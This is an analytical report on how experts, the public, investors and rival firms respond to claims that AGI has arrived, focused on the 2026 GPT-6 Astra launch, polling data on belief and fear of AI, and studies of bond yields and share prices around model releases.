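A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs an annual conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The assessment notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

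The comparison has large gaps. For Turing's game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests on the list, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, would need a robot. The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Around the same time, OpenAI had announced a possible solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped check it.

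Even Gary Marcus, a well-known critic, wrote on launch day that reports suggested a genuine advance (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and objects that it can reason about. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote down the games in a compact code of this sort, and Marcus called that "extraordinarily" vindicating. But he wanted to know how robust the ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

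Marcus also wanted to see Astra try ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

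Forrester, a research and advisory firm, complained that skeptics like Marcus were raising the bar from AGI to superintelligence. The bet's terms partly support this complaint. By the bettors' own count, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would stretch the most capable people alive. An AI that could do only the tasks within reach of ordinary adults and experts would score six. To reach eight, it would also have to do two things that hardly any human can.

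But Marcus and Brundage wrote only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, not that a lower score would show its absence. The list is a reasonable way to alert people to possible AGI, and it is too strict only when used as the minimum standard for AGI.

Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent". To its credit, it used criteria from August 2025, which it could not have fitted to Astra. The criteria require a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. Forrester judged that Astra easily met the requirement for building tools, met the one for learning "just barely" because it forgets everything when a session ends, and was weakest at collaboration.

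Forrester's first stage of AGI covers systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision, which many researchers would not call general. Forrester's main evidence on tools is that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. The company mentions this in the same sentence as the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize saw those libraries in a third harness, which gave Astra a place to run code. ARC Prize's human players had no such help, and it warned that results from this harness reflect the model and its tools together.

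Experts can also disagree because they give weight to different results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the same as its predecessor. Astra's rate of making things up was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal test and 51% in a different test by Artificial Analysis. Both tests showed a large improvement over the previous model, but a reader who saw only the first figure would think Astra much more reliable than one who saw only the second.

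Some of OpenAI's numbers changed after publication as well. Fortune compared saved copies of the launch page and found five altered figures, including a hallucination rate that dropped to 2% during launch day and later went back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. The Next Web reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changes were more innocent, because models and test settings are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Outsiders can't tell from the edits alone which explanation is right.

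### The argument in *Nature*

Academics had already had much the same argument in February, seven months before Astra. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. The four academics, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, assumed that humans have general intelligence, then asked what would count as evidence of it in a machine judged by the same standard.

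Chen and colleagues cited as evidence a Turing test in which human judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also cited gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and theorems that AI systems had helped mathematicians prove. They criticized skeptics who always predict that machines will fail just beyond what they have achieved so far, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

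Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer one on Marcus's newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argued that the comment had confused high scores on particular tasks with general intelligence. They said that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that most researchers understood it that way for years. They argued that recent writers had then weakened the term, while companies had growing commercial reasons to prefer the weaker version.

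So each side accused the other of moving the standard. Both accusations have some historical basis. Musser notes that AI researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance, whereas the leading labs now try to erase it. He also reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability, as the DeepMind levels do, and counts even the first, barely articulate language models as general. Someone who cares mostly about breadth can therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who also expects great skill can say it hasn't arrived, and both can be right about what the models do.

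Other veterans of the field have different criteria. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who had been working with Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games partly answers the February objection, though only within a narrow format. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had objected to fixed sets of tasks and asked for competence in unfamiliar situations, and ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system copes with games it hasn't seen before. In September Marcus still doubted that the ability would hold up elsewhere. The February reply had already raised that doubt, so on this point at least he had not added a new requirement after the old one was met.

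### How the same news can widen a disagreement

Experts who agree on the definition of AGI and reason correctly can still disagree more after an announcement than before it. The invented numbers below show how.

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has built AGI, and another thinks it is 40%. The company then announces that it has. Both experts judge that such an announcement is four times likelier if the company has AGI than if it doesn't. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by it:

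odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The first expert's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or about 17%. The second expert's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which become 8 to 3, or about 73%. An independent team then runs a test that both experts accept, and the result is 20 times more likely if AGI exists than if it doesn't.

| | Before | After the announcement | After the shared test |
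|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 17% | 81% |
| Second expert | 40% | 73% | 98% |
| Gap in percentage points | 35 | 55 | 17 |

The announcement widened the gap between the two experts from 35 percentage points to 55, although both gave it the same weight as evidence. The second expert's odds stayed about 13 times the first's, so measured in odds, their disagreement didn't change. But a minister who asks for advice will hear 17% from one and 73% from the other, and will probably conclude that the experts are further apart than before.

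A third person might think the company would have made the announcement whether or not it had built AGI. Their likelihood ratio is one, so the announcement doesn't change their estimate. This is a sensible way to treat some speakers. Huang, for example, had told investors on an earnings call before Astra's launch that the milestone was senseless and that AGI was in some respects already here, according to TechSpot. Other evidence could still persuade this third person. If they started at 5% and accepted the independent test, they would move to about 51%.

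The test brings the experts' estimates closer together only because both accept that its result is 20 times more likely if AGI exists. The regress returns if they disagree about that figure. Suppose the first expert suspects that the result came mostly from the harness and considers it only twice as likely if AGI exists. That expert would move from 17% to about 30%, while the second would still reach 98%. The gap would then be nearly 70 points, twice what it was before the announcement and the test.

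The example also assumes that both experts mean the same thing by AGI. If they don't, they are assigning probabilities to different statements.

### Money, careers and reputations

Most of the people who judged Astra had something at stake. Brockman helps run a company whose value depends partly on how close people think it is to AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there". By September he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Forrester ended its verdict by inviting clients to book a guidance session. ARC Prize's benchmarks are useful only while there is a gap left to measure.

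The critics have interests too, though usually with less money at stake. Marcus has spent decades arguing that the dominant approach to AI is flawed, and has written several books about intelligence. In an October 2025 lecture he called society's investment in the idea that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet". He would be embarrassed to announce that the bet had succeeded. His wager with Brundage is also mostly about reputation. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, but both promised to give their money to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

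Experts can disagree sincerely when they start with different expectations and then see different evidence. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs building it, where they work with the newest systems every day, often months before anyone else sees them, while people who doubt it are more likely to become critics and collect examples of failure. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at Astra and skeptics did not.

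Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, looks for the cause in how the industry raises money. He argues that AGI attracts investment partly because the promise is vague and distant, so nobody can show that it has failed. This gives investors a reason to keep believing and founders a reason to keep the promise open. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's promoters, so it can explain why such claims keep coming but can't show whether a particular one is false. It also fits promises about the future better than claims that AGI already exists, because people can at least ask to see a system that a company says it has.

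Outsiders can allow for these interests by giving more weight to a remark that hurts the speaker than to one that helps them. By that standard, Marcus's praise for Astra is better evidence of a real advance than Huang's congratulations. But his praise wasn't entirely against his interest, since he praised Astra most warmly for doing what he had spent nearly a decade telling the field to do.

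## How would public opinion divide?

Most people who hear an AGI claim will never read a benchmark report. They will learn that some experts accept the claim and others reject it. They will differ in whether they believe it, how much they fear the technology, and what they want done about it, and a person's view on one of these doesn't determine their view on the others. A programmer might believe the company and be delighted, while a retired teacher might dismiss the claim as marketing and still want the government to stop the company's work.

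Pollsters have asked a lot about people's fears of AI and their views on AI policy, but very little about whether they would believe a claim of AGI. Several organizations polled Americans about AI in the weeks after Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remark, but none seems to have asked whether people believed him. Nor does any published experiment seem to have shown people an AGI announcement and measured their response. Predictions of how the public would divide therefore have to rely on answers to related questions.

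### Who would believe it

In July 2026, about six weeks before Astra's launch, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 American adult citizens to compare AI with people. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better and 18% said it is worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said AI is better and 28% said it is worse. For creativity, 25% said AI is better and 37% said it is worse.

These answers suggest that many people would accept that a machine knows more than they do, but fewer would accept that it matches humans at nearly everything. The answers are only a rough guide, since someone who thinks AI is merely as good as people can still call it AGI.

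People who use AI a lot were more likely to call it better than humans on all three kinds of question, but that doesn't make them better judges. Researchers led by Rutgers surveyed 5,154 American adults that summer, and the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. If a company kept its AGI closed to outsiders, heavy users would also be judging it by their experience with older products.

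Opinion would also depend on what people already expect, because somebody who expects AGI needs less evidence to believe that it has arrived. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and most of them thought AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities, according to Android Central. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, found in 2023 that about one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Few researchers would have agreed, though sentience is different from AGI.

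### The belief that laboratories hide AGI

In a commercial survey by GetSolved in August 2026, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 28 said they think AI companies already have AGI and are keeping it secret.

That number is weak evidence. Commercial online panels usually recruit people who sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. A pollster can adjust such a sample to match the population's age and region, but volunteers may still differ from other people, and some click through carelessly to collect the reward. Pew Research Center showed in 2024 how badly this can distort results for young adults. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% of that age group agreed.

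YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and the Rutgers researchers used a sample of volunteers, so the same caution applies to both to some degree. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel, whose members are invited at random. No probability-based survey seems to have covered hidden AGI.

The wording would also matter. A person who says that AI companies are "hiding" something may mean only that they keep stronger models than the ones they sell, which is true, or that they have built AGI and are lying about it.

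People who hold the stronger belief find a company's denial as hard to believe as its claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a company has AGI. They also think that a company with AGI would admit it only 10% of the time, and that a company without AGI would falsely claim to have it 30% of the time. If the company announces AGI, their estimate should fall to about 18%, because they think a company without AGI is three times as likely to make that announcement. If the company denies having AGI, their estimate should rise to about 46%, because they think a company with AGI is more likely to deny having it than a company without it.

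Such a person could reasonably conclude that the announced system is a decoy and that the company is keeping the real one to itself. The company can't talk them out of this, because they already have a reason to dismiss anything it says.

### How afraid people are

The measured level of fear depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. On 13–15 September, Public First, a London research firm polling for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults a blunter question: how great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an earlier poll by the magazine The Argument, which asked 3,008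 registered voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

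A headline writer could accurately cite any of these numbers. The first includes people who are only somewhat worried about something that might happen, so it is a poor measure of how many expect a catastrophe.

People who fear AI also don't always treat it as a priority. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. They may not have meant "likely" very seriously, or they may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. The poll took place before the events of the summer, so more voters may prioritize AI now.

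The September claims don't seem to have changed people's general opinion of AI much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up from 44% in an earlier poll, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. That was the highest share in the series, but only three points above August, a difference small enough to be chance.

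Even a larger change would have been hard to attribute to the AGI claims, because two warnings about harm from AI came between Brockman's remark and the Politico poll. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Most of the September questions were also about harm, so these warnings could have affected the answers.

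In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. An AGI claim could therefore frighten even people who doubt that AI will ever turn against humans on its own, because it would suggest that a company or a foreign state controls a powerful tool.

### What people want done

Large majorities want AI companies to be more careful, but support for stopping development is lower and depends on which other answers the pollster offers. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Politico's respondents had to choose between saying that AI is good enough now and development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and Reuters/Ipsos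 asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Politico | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% say a slowdown would be good, 13% bad |

When polls offer slowing down as an option, many people prefer it to stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Politico's 48% probably includes many people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

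Politico's question also combines two opinions, that AI development should pause and that today's AI is good enough. Someone who wants a pause but hopes for much better medical AI can choose the pause option only by agreeing with both. An AGI claim might make that option more attractive, because people who believe machines already match humans have a reason to think today's AI is good enough.

Independent testing is more popular than either a pause or a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. Part of the appeal may be that people can favor this without deciding whether an AGI claim is true. Demand for more regulation also predates the September news. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government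 had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Americans also tend to put AI safety ahead of competing with other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar split in a Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

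But they gave these answers while American companies appeared to be leading. If China announced AGI and nobody could verify the claim, some of the people who now prefer caution might decide that caution had become too risky for the country. There is a hint of this in the Politico poll, where nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

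### Outside the United States

Public First asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept their country falling behind if that made AI safer, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026).

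Other surveys are much more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though anxiety rose too. These findings can all be true, because someone may enjoy a translation app and still see a moderate risk of disaster.

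People in English-speaking countries are unusually negative about AI. When YouGov asked whether AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, only 25–28% said yes in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than four in ten were neutral or didn't know when asked about AI's merits. Many people in those countries would therefore hear an AGI claim without already having a firm opinion about AI.

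People in China seem much more positive about AI than Americans. In 2024 Ipsos surveys cited in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos polls online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Views on AI products also don't show whether Chinese people would believe an AGI claim by their own government, or how they would react to an American one.

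### Party, trust or personal use

American opinion on AI doesn't follow party as closely as opinion on most political issues, though the gap varies with the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump's voters and 17% of his Democratic opponent's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% on the right and 72% on the left. On policy, 58% of the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% of the right.

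YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". But party doesn't yet determine which AI risks people fear. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that, in a poll of 1,004 voters earlier in the year, 58% of Republicans were worried about AI eventually taking control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters.

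Democrats and Republicans may be starting to divide over the pace of AI development. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64% of Americans thought so, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Shorouk News' *استطلاع* put the share at about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. But different organizations ran the polls, which could explain part of the change.

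Experiments show that voters sometimes follow their party in this way. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), American students who knew which party supported a welfare proposal mostly sided with their own party, whether the proposed benefits were generous or meagre. John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found a weaker effect. When people received detailed information about a policy, that information influenced them at least as much as their party's position did.

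An AGI claim that outsiders cannot check would give people little information of that kind, so party leaders would probably have more influence than usual, provided they agreed among themselves. Trump favors fast development, but his ally Steve Bannon has joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in calling for federal action, so voters who wanted to follow the right would get two different signals. In a March poll for NBC News, voters trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

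Public reaction to an AGI claim could depend more on what the claim implies for jobs than on ideology. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey in 11 countries that gave people different scenarios for AI at work. Support for strict rules was highest when workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. The scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, and its effect was larger than the difference between left and right. The survey dates from spring 2024 and the scenarios did not mention AGI, but the results suggest that people would react differently to an AGI claim if the developer also said the system would replace workers such as accountants.

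The public would not divide evenly, because trust in AI companies is too low. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. But distrust doesn't necessarily lead to disbelief. Someone who considers an executive greedy may still think his engineers are brilliant, and may find the claim more alarming as a result. People also seem to distinguish between executives and researchers. Dima (2026) writes in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the public considered the researchers' warnings genuine. An AGI claim might therefore be more convincing coming from a worried employee than from the chief executive.

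Independent experts could help people decide whether to believe an AGI claim, but only if people trust them and can tell what most of them think. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. If scientists became the main judges of an AGI claim, opinion about the claim could therefore split by party.

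Visible disagreement among experts can also weaken support for action. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that Americans' support fell when they were told of even modest dissent among scientists. The same might happen with policies that depend on AGI being real, such as emergency aid for workers it is about to replace. Dissent would be less likely to reduce support for safety testing, which people already favored in September while experts argued over Astra.

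Personal use probably affects belief most directly, since heavy users already rate AI's abilities more highly. It may also reduce fear. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. This doesn't prove that use reduces fear, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. Young adults are another reason for caution, since Gallup (2026) found that they had become more skeptical of AI on several measures, and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60 in the October AP-NORC poll.

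So heavy AI users might be more likely to believe the claim, while party might have more influence on what people want done than on whether they believe it. Many people would have no opinion. In the Politico poll, 22% couldn't choose between pausing and continuing, although only 16% of Trump's voters and 13% of his opponent's were unsure. People who had voted for neither candidate must have been much less certain. They may also pay the least attention to news about AI, and an AGI claim would not necessarily change that.

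### Would people panic?

In a King's College London study, 22% of the British public and 34% of university students thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. But these are predictions about how other people will behave, and such predictions tend to be too pessimistic. Sociologists have studied fires, floods and bombing raids since the 1950s, and early researchers such as Enrico Quarantelli found that people rarely fled in panic. They usually looked for information, contacted their families and helped those nearby.

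An AGI claim differs from a fire because there is nothing to escape and the danger may not exist. A closer parallel is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Residents couldn't see or measure the radiation, and the company and officials gave conflicting accounts. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, which applied to a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. They mostly went calmly, in their own cars, to stay with friends and relatives.

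The residents were sensible to leave, since they couldn't tell whom to believe and leaving was little trouble. After an AGI claim, people might similarly take precautions that nobody had recommended, such as putting off a large purchase or changing a course of study. Each decision could be calm and reasonable, but if millions of people made such decisions in the same month, the effects could be large even if the claim turned out to be false.

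## How would investors and rival companies respond?

Investors in AI companies would have to decide whether to keep or sell their shares before experts agreed on whether an AGI claim was true, so share prices would start to move within minutes of the claim. They could move a lot even if most investors thought the claim was false.

An AGI claim can move share prices even if investors think it is probably false. Suppose a chipmaker's shares would be worth $200 if AGI exists and $100 if it doesn't, while a software company's shares would be worth $50 if AGI exists and $100 if it doesn't. Investors who see a 5% chance of AGI would pay $105 for the chipmaker and $97.50 for the software company. If an announcement raises that chance to 15%, the chipmaker's price rises almost 10% to $115, and the software company's falls about 5% to $92.50.

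### DeepSeek's cost claim

The best-known example of investors reacting to an AI claim they couldn't fully check is about training costs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and said the model R1 was built on had cost about $5.6 million to train. If good models were that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer Nvidia chips. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

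Anyone could download R1 and test it, but outsiders couldn't audit what DeepSeek had spent. The $5.6 million also covered less than many headlines suggested. In a technical report published a month earlier, DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company said this covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, soon estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. In September 2025, DeepSeek added in a *Nature* paper that turning the underlying model into R1 had cost another $294,000. None of this proved the original figure false, but investors had wanted to know how much it costs to become a company that can build such a model, which the figure didn't cover.

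Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, and by July the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month before the crash, but prices moved only after R1 came out and the company's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. Attention therefore seems to have mattered as much as the information.

### Bond yields around model releases

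The share price of an AI company reflects both how good investors think the technology is and who they think will profit from it. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. In a simple version of the theory they start from:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (γ × expected growth) + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

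People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the formula for interest rates, γ (gamma) measures how strong this effect is. At the extremes, human extinction or vast abundance would make saving pointless. A fuller version of the formula subtracts a term for uncertainty, because people save more when they are unsure about the future. If investors thought AGI was bringing fast growth or disaster closer, interest rates should rise under this formula.

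The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Other news moves bond yields too, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes around these dates with those around randomly chosen dates in the same year. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

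So yields moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, with γ set at 2, the results mean that an average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. It would be strange if investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, each time AI improved.

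Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Or good news about AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. One of the economists who proposed this second explanation defends it in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

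In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 models, including 23 with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of AGI forward and releases that pushed them back, which conflicts with the newer result from Andrews and Farboodi. He was also puzzled by the size of their original estimates, which together imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged only about 4.25%.

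These studies are reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI news, but they are not a reliable guide to whether yields would rise or fall after an AGI claim. They also cover models that customers could soon try, whereas investors would have less evidence for judging a claim about a closed system.

The effect of a single claim on bond yields would be very hard to detect. The yield on ten-year government bonds was 4.77% on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and briefly passed 5% eleven days later. Yields usually fall after a closed release, but oil prices, inflation and heavy government borrowing were all pushing them up at the time.

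### What markets did after the Astra launch

Share prices rose on launch day, but probably not because of AGI. Veiga's *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (2026) reported a 1.1% gain in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and attributed it to falling bond yields without mentioning Astra. Nvidia rose 1.8% after saying it would buy Hugging Face for $13 billion. The next day the S&P 500 lost 0.4% after a strong jobs report made higher interest rates more likely, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/4/2026* (2026).

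Software shares reacted more clearly. On 8 September, the first trading day after Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" post, Salesforce and Intuit fell about 4% and ServiceNow fell 5%, according to 中财网's *AI新模型重燃软件股危机 标普500承压下跌* (2026), a Chinese market report. Investors feared that Astra would compete with specialized software. In The Straits Times' *S&P 500 falls as AI worries hit software makers* (2026), the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek says the model had "reignited the software disruption fears". But an index of software shares had also fallen on the previous trading day, before Huang posted. These fears also don't depend on whether the model is AGI, since a model that can do people's taxes threatens Intuit either way.

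Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September. Two days later, an index of chip shares fell 5.9% and Nvidia fell 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by between 4% and 7.4%. The prospect of a slowdown can explain both movements, because a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and give software companies more time before AI models could replace their products. Oil prices and bond yields were also unsettling investors that day, but they can't easily explain why software rose while chips fell.

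Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also rose that morning, although they are among the biggest spenders on AI. The analyst Gil Luria, interviewed for *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), said this was because if AI progress slows, these companies can stop building data centers and earn money from the ones they have, while Nvidia would lose their orders.

Spending and revenue also mattered more to investors than the AGI label in December. Nvidia fell 8.3% on the morning of 4 December after a report that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*. That was about four times its fall after Huang's post, although Huang was also under scrutiny over advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. An AGI claim would probably affect prices most if it came with financial news,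 such as a huge chip order or a customer's plan to replace its accountants with AI.

### What a claimant can gain

When investors expect more of a company, it can raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller stake. If they value it at $500 billion, it must sell 2% of its shares to raise $10 billion, but at $1 trillion it sells only 1%. The company keeps the money even if the excitement fades, so an AGI claim needs to convince investors only until the sale is complete. Investors will also pay for just the possibility of a breakthrough. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

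OpenAI and Anthropic both made striking announcements while investors were waiting for them to go public. Greg Brockman made his "AGI era" remarks on 3 September. Nine days later, *Fortune* published an interview in which Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the same month one of its mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

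The timing alone is not evidence of motive. Companies that need this much money are nearly always preparing to raise some, so almost anything they announce will come shortly before or after a sale of shares.

### Why the law has trouble with the word "AGI"

American securities law punishes companies that knowingly or recklessly mislead investors about important facts, and it covers private companies as well as listed ones. In April 2025, for example, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed the app's purchases. According to the charges, workers overseas completed them by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

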